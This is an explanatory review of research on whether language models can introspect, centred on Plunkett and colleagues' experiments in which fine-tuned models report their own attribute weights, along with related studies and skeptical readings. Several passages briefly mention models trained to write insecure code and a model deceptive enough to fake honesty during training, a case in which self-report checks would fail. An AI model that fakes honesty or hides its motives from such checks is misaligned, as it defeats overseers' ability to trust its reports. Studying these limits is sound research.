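# Dillon Plunkett's introspection results, related studies and skeptical readings

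## What Plunkett and his co-authors tested and found

Researchers who study introspection in large language models test whether a model can correctly explain its choices. A chatbot that prefers one apartment to another will readily give a reason if asked, but the reason may be a plausible story that anybody could have made up from the two listings. Checking whether it is true requires an independent measurement of how the model chooses, which nobody has in ordinary use. In May 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris, Keerthi Reddy and Jorge Morales posted *Self-Interpretability*, which provides such a measurement for one narrow kind of decision. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose according to random preferences, measured the preferences the models had learned, and asked the models to describe them. The answers were moderately accurate, and further training improved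 them.

Plunkett is chief scientist at Eleos AI Research, where he leads empirical work on the sentience, moral status and possible well-being of AI systems. According to his biography at MATS, a research fellowship programme, he was previously an Anthropic Fellow and a postdoc in the Subjectivity Lab.

A self-report is what a model says about its own states, tendencies or ways of deciding. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties that a good self-report should have. A report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process it describes caused it. They use the word "introspection" only for reports with both properties. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example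 of a report that is accurate but ungrounded. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) treat this access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. If a model can pass a test using only cues in the prompt, passing is not evidence that it has privileged access.

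Plunkett and his co-authors use the word "introspection" more loosely. They call one of their procedures "introspection training" because they prompt the model to introspect, but they say they are agnostic about whether it does. They also explicitly disclaim any implication of consciousness, as Singh and colleagues note.

### Giving the models preferences that nobody could guess

Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as a taste for risk, and found that the models could describe them. Plunkett and his co-authors adapted the method to choices between options described by numbers. Experiment 1 used 100 fictional agents, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth might choose between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each kind of option had five quantitative attributes, which for Bourne's vacuums were suction power, noise,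 dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency.

For each agent, the researchers randomly drew five attribute weights from −100 to +100, which set how much each attribute counted for or against an option. They then generated 50 choices per agent, 5,000 in all, and fine-tuned the models on them. Each training example contained two options with their attribute values and the letter of the option the agent would pick, but never the weights.

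The characters kept the 100 decisions distinct and avoided a clash with whatever earlier training had taught the models to deny having preferences of their own. Plunkett and his co-authors have since run similar experiments without characters and report similar results.

The rule behind the choices is a weighted sum. Each attribute value is first put on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value the attribute can take and 1 the highest. The agent picks the option with the larger total:

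$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that Macbeth likes large condos, dislikes long commutes and, for no reason anyone could guess, dislikes high ceilings.

| Attribute | Weight | A: value | A: contribution | B: value | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 0.7 | 56 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Commute | −40 | 0.2 | −8 | 0.6 | −24 |
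| Natural light | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.9 | −54 | 0.3 | −18 |
| Quiet | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Total | | | 11 | | 13 |

Condo B wins, 13 to 11. Condo A is larger and has the shorter commute, so most people would probably have chosen it, but its high ceilings lowered its score by 36 points relative to B. The training example gives the model only the ten raw values and the letter B. Many other sets of weights would also have produced a B, so one example narrows them down only a little, and the model has to find weights that fit all 50 examples.

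To check whether the fine-tuned models had learned the weights, the researchers gave them new choices and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here estimates how strongly each difference between two options pushes the model towards one of them. For the two condos, the differences (A minus B) are 0.3, −0.4, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.1. Given enough such rows and the choice made in each, the regression recovers the weights that best account for the choices.

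The researchers drew the target weights, then used regression to estimate the learned weights from the model's behaviour after training. The two sets correlated at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked, though imperfectly. The researchers suspect that the deviations come from common-sense biases the models already had, for example that most people would like a larger condo. Because of these deviations, they judge a model's reports against the learned weights. If Macbeth's target weight for ceiling height is −60 but the model decides as though it were −35, then −35 is the correct answer.

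### Asking for the weights

To get a report, the researchers gave the model a prompt much like the decision prompt, with the same character and a pair of options. This time they asked how heavily the model believed it had weighted each of the five dimensions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and told it to give only those five numbers, not a decision.

The models made each report in a fresh context window, where they couldn't see their earlier choices and so couldn't infer their preferences from them. A person can make that kind of inference without looking inward. If she notices that she has turned down six apartments with high ceilings, she can work out that she dislikes high ceilings.

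It also makes the question slightly odd, because the prompt refers to "your decision" when that context window contains no decision by the model. The experiment therefore tests a standing disposition, how the model tends to decide for Macbeth. Singh and colleagues report that Plunkett and his co-authors also see the test as concerning stable traits, not the computation behind any single answer.

The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

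Plunkett and his co-authors also checked whether the models could have guessed some of their answers from common sense, since people tend to want similar things in a condo. The weights were random, which should rule this out. As a control, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, without the preference training, and compared the answers with the weights that the fine-tuned models had learned. The correlations were .10 and −.01, so background knowledge about what Macbeth or anyone else might want was close to useless here. The control seems to answer the question of guessing fairly completely.

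*[Correction: the end of that last sentence is garbled. It should read: "Background knowledge about what Macbeth or anyone else might want was close to useless here."]*

A correlation of .5 means that the reported weights account for about a quarter of the variation in the learned ones (the square of .5), not that half the reports were right. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, a report would get the direction right, for or against, about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing. The correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score a perfect 1. Because it pools 500 attributes from 100 agents, it cannot show whether the reports were middling throughout or good for some agents and worthless for others. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the learned weights, which are themselves estimates.

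Atkinson and colleagues also found the effect outside OpenAI's models, in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but could not report the weights they used.

### Training the reports

In Experiment 2, the researchers tested whether practice makes the models' reports more accurate. They fine-tuned the models a second time, on correct weight reports for 50 of the agents, and tested them on the other 50. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the weights were random, the answers for the first 50 agents held no information about the rest, so memorising them could not explain the improvement.

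It is harder to say what the models did learn. They may have become better at using whatever information they have about their own choices. They may also have learned something simpler about the task, for example that a correct answer is often a negative number for an attribute most people like. A model that already had the information but tended to avoid implausible answers would improve from learning that alone.

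Experiment 3 tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. This time the second round of fine-tuning covered all 100 original agents, and the test used 100 new ones, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models made 100 decisions for each new agent, relying on their own ideas of what that character would want, and a regression again estimated the weights. The correlation between these native weights and the models' reports rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. The reported 95% interval for the overall gain runs from .21 to .35.

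The starting figures of .46 and .40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights behind these preferences were not randomly assigned. If a model uses common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to describe the choice, the two will agree without introspection. Atkinson and colleagues propose this explanation for their similar finding that, before any preference training, all but the smallest of their Qwen3 models gave reports that beat chance. The gain after training is more informative, because it shows that the training carried over to preferences it had not instilled, as Plunkett and his co-authors rightly stress. But it leaves open how much of the new accuracy comes from better use of common sense.

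### The comparison with people

Plunkett and his co-authors write that the highest correlation anyone has observed between people's reported and true weights is about .80, similar to what their trained models reached. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported that figure, and its first author also worked on the model experiments. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, with nine attributes per option, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

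| Study | Average of each person's correlation | One regression over everyone | The same, without people who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for all | .80 | .65 | .44 |
| Homes, new choices for each person | .86 | .74 | .58 |
| Movies | .57 | .52 | .43 |

So .80 is not the highest average in the study. The middle column is a closer comparison for the model figures, because they pool the attributes of all agents. By that measure, the trained models did about as well as the best human group. The last column matters because roughly half the participants in the home studies decided on one attribute alone and only had to name it to score almost perfectly. The task was seldom that easy for the models, because their weights were random.

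Other differences favored the people in one respect and the models in another. The people had just made their choices and could reason back from their memory of them, which the models could not do. To measure how much such reasoning could achieve, Morris and colleagues paid observers to infer a participant's weights from the choices alone. The observers did fairly well, though their average correlations were lower than the participants' own by .17 for homes and .25 for movies. The models, unlike the people, had trained on correct answers. The comparison shows that .75 is a good score on this sort of task, but it is no evidence that models and people reach it in the same way.

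### What the authors claim and what they decline to claim

In the May paper, Plunkett and his co-authors claim that the models can report quantitative details of how they decide, that training makes the reports more accurate, and that the improvement extends to choices outside the preference training. They argue that neither common sense nor observation of the models' own behaviour can explain the accuracy for the random weights. In a later summary, they infer that the models must be using "some kind of privileged self-knowledge". Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but say the knowledge is privileged only relative to an observer who sees a single context. Someone who could sample the model's choices could also estimate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them.

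Plunkett and his co-authors claim very little about mechanism. They did not test whether the models introspect, and they allow that fine-tuning may have instilled both the weights and a disposition to report them. They tested only reports about choices between options with several attributes. The experiments measure only what a model can report when asked, so they do not show that it will volunteer its reasons. The authors hope such training could help expose dangerous motives, such as a drive for power, but they concede that it would not work on a model already deceptive enough to fake honesty during training.

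The word "introspect" appears in the May 2025 version of the abstract but not in the November 2025 version, which refers to the models' "capacity to explain their own functioning". The later abstract still says that the models can "accurately report" their preferences. The phrase "with moderate accuracy", from the authors' own summary, better describes correlations of .54 and .50.

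## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider could

After ruling out guesswork, Plunkett and colleagues concluded that the accurate reports must reflect "behavioral self-awareness". A more direct test of privileged access is to compare the model's accuracy about itself with that of an outsider that has studied its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues devised such a test in *Looking Inward* (2024), and arguments on both sides still start from their results.

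### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, if a model would continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct prediction for the second character of its output would be "i". The researchers asked for this prediction in a separate context window, quoting only the opening words. They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

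Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct answers about itself and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To create an outsider, they fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, each served as the other's outsider.

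| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

A difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage, because it appears in both directions. More data did not help the outside model much, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 beat the outside model predicting it by only 0.8 points.

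A second result is harder to attribute to the training examples, because they contained only each model's most likely answer. If a model asked for an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. Training Llama on its own answers cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

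The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these prompts asked about hypothetical behaviour. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had been relying on memorised facts about its former behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answer more often than the new one.

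The ability was narrow. The models could not beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would drop its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

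### Computing the answer and reading it off

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. It would be using the same computation that normally produces the continuation, plus one more step. This would explain the failures on long responses, since a model can hardly compute a whole movie review before writing its first word. It also fits the results on probabilities, although the researchers did not look inside the models to check.

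Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is privileged access but call it "a very specific and limited kind of introspection". A model that simulates its answer learns what it would say but not why it would say it. Binder and colleagues concede that anyone who wants the same information can get it by running the model. Singh and colleagues add that the extra step operates on the simulated answer and requires no representation of the process that produced it. Robert Long, one of Binder's co-authors, writes in his reading list *Internal experience machines* that some researchers call such results "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

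Reporting attribute weights seems to require more than simulating a single choice. If a model simulates Macbeth's choice between two condos, it gets an A or a B, which is compatible with many sets of weights. To find the weights, it would have to simulate a series of choices and fit weights to them before writing the first number. That seems unlikely, so if the reports do rest on privileged access, it is probably a different kind from the one Binder and colleagues had in mind.

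### From one broad trait to many weights

The method for asking about causes came from *Tell me about yourself*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples of consistently risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, none of which named the tendency. When asked about themselves in a fresh context, the models described the tendency they had acquired. The same happened with other behaviour. For example, models that had learned to write insecure code would state "The code I write is insecure".

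Plunkett and colleagues kept this method but replaced the single trait with hundreds of random numerical weights, which let them measure how accurate a report was and not just whether its direction was correct.

The random weights also address an objection to the earlier study. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that Betley's models may have relied on associations from their original training. Insecure code often appears on the internet next to comments calling it insecure, so a model that has learned to produce such code may easily produce the description too. But nothing on the internet links Macbeth to a dislike of high ceilings. This makes the weight reports better evidence than the trait reports, though both leave open whether the fine-tuning taught the description along with the behaviour.

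### The similarity objection

Song, Hu and Mahowald also question whether a model that predicts itself better than an outsider does must have special access to itself. If models are better at predicting models that resemble them, each will predict itself best even without special access, because it resembles itself most. Binder and colleagues gave the outsider the same training examples but did not control for this resemblance.

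Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other uses the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers that started its training.

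One model's answers tracked another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. The result was the same in a second experiment, where models judged which of two words better continues a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation. It also held among the largest models.

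Song, Hu and Mahowald's result does not contradict Binder's finding, because they gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also failed without it. Their grammar task was also poorly suited to detecting an insider's advantage, since the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25. Their demand for a closely related outsider still applies to Binder's study, because GPT-4o and Llama are not closely related.

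Later work gives this demand some support. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest insider advantages so far. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect Qwen's answer. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. But in another task, describing which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as the target itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 to the target's 76.2. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Because a closely related model shared the target's advantage over Qwen, that advantage does not reflect access that only the target has.

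Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, even over an unrelated model. Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size had to predict whether an edit to a prompt, such as renaming the parameters in a piece of code, would change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained each one on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

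Self-simulation would account for much of this pattern. A nearly identical model that simulates its own answer will usually reach the target's answer too, so it can predict the target well without having studied it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models model themselves better than other models do, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But he denies that the results demonstrate introspective mechanisms with explicit awareness of the model's own processing. That seems about right for Binder's results, which show that a model can use its own machinery to predict itself. This gives it an advantage over an unrelated model, but perhaps not over a closely related one.

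### A stricter definition

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for introspection than the "lightweight" definition it responds to, which comes from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025). Under the lightweight definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state is among the causes of the description. Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model that judged its own temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks words, from a sentence it had just written.

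Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can then correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever is a cause of his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

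They then repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. The test is easy to criticize, since temperature acts on the probabilities that come out of the network and leaves no trace inside it except through the words already chosen. The definition matters more, because it requires a self-report to provide something that an outsider could not get as easily.

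### Applying both standards to the weight reports

Plunkett and colleagues did not test an outsider like Binder's, which would be a second model trained on GPT-4o's choices and then asked for GPT-4o's weights. The models in their common-sense control had not seen those choices. If a second model trained on the choices could state the weights with a correlation of about .54, GPT-4o's own reports would contain nothing that an outsider lacked. This is an inference from the design and does not show that a second model would match that correlation.

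A related difficulty is that Binder's definition of introspection excludes any fact that can be derived from the training data. The target weights can be derived this way, because 50 choices per character are enough to estimate them. Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, describe reporting such weights as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from evidence spread over its training examples without having those examples in its context. Binder and colleagues contrast that ability with introspection.

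The training data do not reveal how far a model's learned weights depart from the targets. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on identical examples and neither learned the weights perfectly, so one could check whether each model's reports match its own learned weights better than the other's. If they did, the reports would contain information specific to the model. The main results do not include this comparison. Comparing against another model would be even more useful for the native weights, where common sense could still explain the results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of self-knowledge, gives reason to doubt that the reports would pass such a test, because most of its initially positive correlations failed at least one control, and the controls included other models' answers.

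The stricter definition poses a more serious problem because, as Singh and colleagues point out, an outsider can recover the weights from the model's choices. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character. A choice takes no more computation than a report, because the prompt is about as long and the answer is one letter instead of five numbers. A fair test would therefore compare the ten averaged reports with what an outsider could learn for the same computation, from about ten choices.

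A rough calculation suggests that this would be enough. Suppose that the options differ at random and the model always follows its weights. For each attribute, the outsider subtracts the rejected option's value from the chosen option's and adds up the results. If the differences follow a bell curve, then after *n* choices with five attributes the totals correlate with the true weights at about

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{2n+5\pi-2}}$$

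This gives .55 after three choices, which would match the reports before introspection training, and .77 after ten, which would match them afterwards. Real choices are less regular, so an outsider might need to see somewhat more of them.

In the follow-up experiments too, observing the model's choices took fewer prompts than asking it to report its weights, and probably gave more accurate results. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's learned weights from 16 choices, using the probabilities the model gave to A and B, and compared these estimates with the average of 24 reports. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, late in its training, the estimates from choices correlated with the target weights at .92, and the reports correlated with those estimates at .83.

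The weight reports probably do not count as introspection by this standard. They could still be useful where sampling is impractical, for instance when a behaviour is too rare to observe reliably. But the standard concerns a report's value to an outsider, and a report could fail it and still come from the process it describes.

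## Whether the reports come from introspection or from stored self-knowledge

A skeptic could reasonably suspect that the models simply learned the weight reports in training. This could mean four things, and the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues rule out only some of them.

| What the model might be doing | Random weights (Experiments 1 and 2) | Native weights (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
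| Repeating weights it saw in training | Excluded | Excluded |
| Guessing from common sense | Excluded | Possible, but a weaker explanation of the gain from training |
| Reciting a description that training created alongside the preferences | Possible | Possible only if earlier training created both |
| Reporting preferences without representing its own deciding | Possible | Possible |

### Memory and common sense

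The models cannot have repeated the tested weights from memory, because those weights never appeared in their training data. The control with the original models showed that common sense cannot explain the reports of random weights either.

Common sense could account for the reports of native weights, but it is a weaker explanation of why those reports improved after introspection training. The correct answers in that training were the random target weights, which favoured low ceilings as often as high ones. Common sense would not have helped a model answer correctly, so the training gave it no reason to rely on common sense more.

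Some of the gain may come simply from models learning to use negative numbers for dislikes. The report prompt, at least in the version that Atkinson and colleagues print, doesn't explain this convention. A model that strongly favors quiet might therefore give noise a weight of 80, treating the number as a measure of importance, when the correct answer is −80. Training examples with negative numbers would teach it the convention, and it could then use common sense to work out which features should have negative weights. Comparing only the absolute values of the weights before and after training would show how much of the gain this accounts for.

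### Two effects of the same training

Fine-tuning changes a model in whatever way makes the training examples more likely, which can include unintended changes. Training on Macbeth's choices might change how the model compares condos and separately make it more likely to say that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, calling it a "side-effect" of the preference training. Betley and colleagues had the same worry about their risk-seeking models, whose traits and self-descriptions might have "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)".

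In November 2025, Morris and Plunkett named the general problem causal bypassing. To show that a report depends on an internal state, a researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it. The intervention is meant to change the report by changing the state. In a bypass, it changes the state and the report separately, with neither affecting the other. The reports are accurate in both cases, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Fine-tuning can alter many things at once, which makes a bypass quite plausible in the weight experiments.

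Morris and Plunkett care about the difference because training cannot give a model a true description of itself for every situation it will meet. They compare stored self-knowledge to that of a person who has read in a psychology book that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He may correctly say that he is doing this without having noticed himself doing it, and he would probably say the same if he were judging some other way. A report grounded in the process itself would change when the process changed, so it is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

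Stored self-knowledge explains Experiment 3 less easily, since the fine-tuning did not create the native preferences. The models' original training might have created both the preferences and a description of them. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about breakfast could have learned to choose the less sugary cereal and also acquired the belief that sugar counts against a cereal. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from the model reporting common sense about cereal.

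### What Atkinson and colleagues found inside Qwen3

Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o's internals, so Atkinson and colleagues repeated the preference training on Qwen3. They trained adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model, and left the original model unchanged. The training data included choices for 100 characters but no reports.

They compared two checkpoints, copies of the 32-billion-parameter model saved during training, and found that the model learned to make good choices long before it could describe how it was making them. At checkpoint 1000, the learned weights already correlated with the targets at .82, but the model's reports correlated with the learned weights at only about .25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations were .92 and .83.

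If every training example had taught the model both a choice and a matching description, its choices and reports should have improved together. The delay in the reports is only weak evidence against a separate description, which could take longer to form. The delay also did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 31B, where the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

When the researchers let Qwen reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests the model at checkpoint 1000 had the information but could not access it in one step. It might also have used the written reasoning to work out its weights from imagined choices.

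The smaller models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, chose well but ended with negative faithfulness, meaning that the weights they reported tended to be the opposite of their actual weights. A model with no information about its weights would score about zero, so these models apparently had some information but reported it in reverse. The researchers cannot explain this result.

How well a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them. Qwen3-32B processes text in 64 layers. The researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from either end, and checked when the choices and reports stopped following the target weights. This change came five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint that reported well. The researchers suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer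 supplies it.

A second experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 could not report its preference weights after the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, the faithfulness of its reports was around zero or negative. The kind of training was the same in every case, so learning from choices does not by itself determine whether a model can describe its preferences.

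The researchers then asked whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model. For each of a set of characters that neither checkpoint had seen, they trained two small adapters with the same data and settings, one on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on checkpoint 3000. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported well.

They turned each adapter up from nothing to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices, which gave scores *a*, and once for reports, which gave scores *b*. Their measure, attribution similarity, is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

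$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 if the same parts of an adapter matter in the same proportions for choices and reports. For example, if an adapter had only three parts, with importance scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choices and 0, 1 and 3 for reports, the similarity would be 0.1. Adapters with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the adapters with accurate reports, but in the others layer 49 did.

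These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the poor ones to recover the same share of that effect.

One weakness of the comparison is that all the good reporters came from the later checkpoint, so some other effect of longer training might have led the two tasks to share more parts. A test within checkpoint 1000 avoids this problem. Across that checkpoint's 100 characters, attribution similarity correlated with faithfulness at .197, with an interval from .006 to .375. The researchers fairly call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

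Even so, these results count against the idea that the choices and the accurate reports have separate causes. If a model used one set of preferences for choosing and another for describing, the parts that matter for choosing would do little to restore accurate reports. In the models that report accurately, both seem to draw on the same set of preferences. The reports would then be grounded in something the choices depend on, though perhaps not in the act of choosing.

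It is uncertain how far this extends to GPT-4o, because Atkinson and colleagues studied simple linear preferences over five attributes, in models trained with small adapters instead of fully retrained. Their measure distinguishes groups of models, but the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model. They suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports about itself are right but ungrounded.

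### What training on reports teaches

Atkinson and colleagues gave their models no introspection training, so their results do not explain why such training helped GPT-4o. Two other studies trained models on correct reports, then tested what the models' reports depended on, and got opposite results.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) that a model can learn to describe its present behaviour from descriptions of its past behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. The answers it was trained on described its behaviour before this training. The training changed that behaviour somewhat, despite a penalty for drifting. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time.

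Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the model's answers and explanations. The two effects correlated at .89. Without the penalty, the correlation was only .53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The model seems to have learned a connection between its explanations and its behaviour, which depended on the training examples continuing to describe the model roughly accurately.

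Introspection training also used answers that were slightly wrong about the model, because they gave the target weights rather than the learned ones. Plunkett and colleagues chose the target weights so that training could not succeed merely by teaching the models to report their leftover common-sense biases. One could therefore run the same check as Guo and colleagues, testing whether the trained reports are closer to the learned weights where the two sets differ. But self-simulation would help more with the hint task than with the weights, because in that task a model can work out its answer without the hint and compare it with the answer it gave.

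In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. Researchers can overwrite such a quantity while the model runs, which makes it easy to check whether the report depends on it. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports were accurate. But when the researchers substituted a different value, the reports often failed to reflect the change, and for neurons in late layers they usually did no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's activity from the surrounding text.

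Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also overwriting values during training and requiring the model to report the substitutes. The new reports were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, as one would expect from Morris and Plunkett's argument about grounding. But the models could not report on neurons or layers they had not trained on.

Introspection training, like the ordinary fine-tuning in this study, rewarded only correct answers, so its success does not show that the reports became better grounded. The prompt about Macbeth's condos contains no clue to his random weights, so a model that bypassed introspection would need another source, such as stored self-knowledge. Applying the attribution measure to an open model before and after introspection training would help show whether the reports come from introspection or stored self-knowledge.

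### Whether the reports are about a process

A grounded report may still not be introspective. Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection in a strong sense. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that represents something about the model's other states, for example that its answer was a guess.

Reading internal states is not enough to count as introspection, because everything a language model does involves reading them. A model reads its own internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to one in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They apply similar reasoning to the insider advantages that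 Li, Guo and colleagues found in 2025. A model works in its own internal format, so its advantage over another model at explaining itself does not imply a separate capacity for self-observation.

They conclude that the experiments on weight reports control well for privileged access but leave open whether the reports involve second-order computation, since a model could retrieve a fact about itself without monitoring how it decides. The findings in Qwen3 do not change this. If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, that preference could simply be a fact about Macbeth, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". Someone who knows that his aunt hates lilies can choose flowers for her and describe her taste without examining his own mind. Plunkett and his co-authors later dropped the characters, but a stored "I dislike high ceilings" could still guide both the model's choices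 and its reports.

Attribute weights also may not describe an internal process. The regression summarises a pattern in the model's choices, and any procedure that produced the same pattern would yield the same weights. The model might multiply each attribute by a number and add up the results, or it might compare each new condo with examples memorised during training. A report of the weights would be equally accurate in either case.

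Guo and colleagues separate studies of whether models notice outside tampering from studies of whether they can "model their own output distribution". They place their own work and Binder's in the second group, and the weight reports seem to belong there too. The title of the 2025 paper refers to describing "complex internal processes", which is more than the experiments measured. The work on Qwen3 partly supports this description, because it suggests that something inside the model shapes both the choices and the reports, but it does not show that the model computes a weighted sum.

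Requiring second-order computation is a strict standard, and Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for it. They also note that on some philosophical accounts, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others, which is an easier standard to meet. As evidence that a model meets the stricter standard, they suggest checking whether its other processes use the supposed self-representation, for instance to decide when to hedge. In the condo task, one could ask a model to allow for its own dislike of high ceilings in its next choices, and see whether it corrects by about the right amount. Success would show that the model can use what it reports to adjust its choices, but would not prove that it monitors its own decision-making.

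## Anthropic's concept-injection experiments and the objections to them

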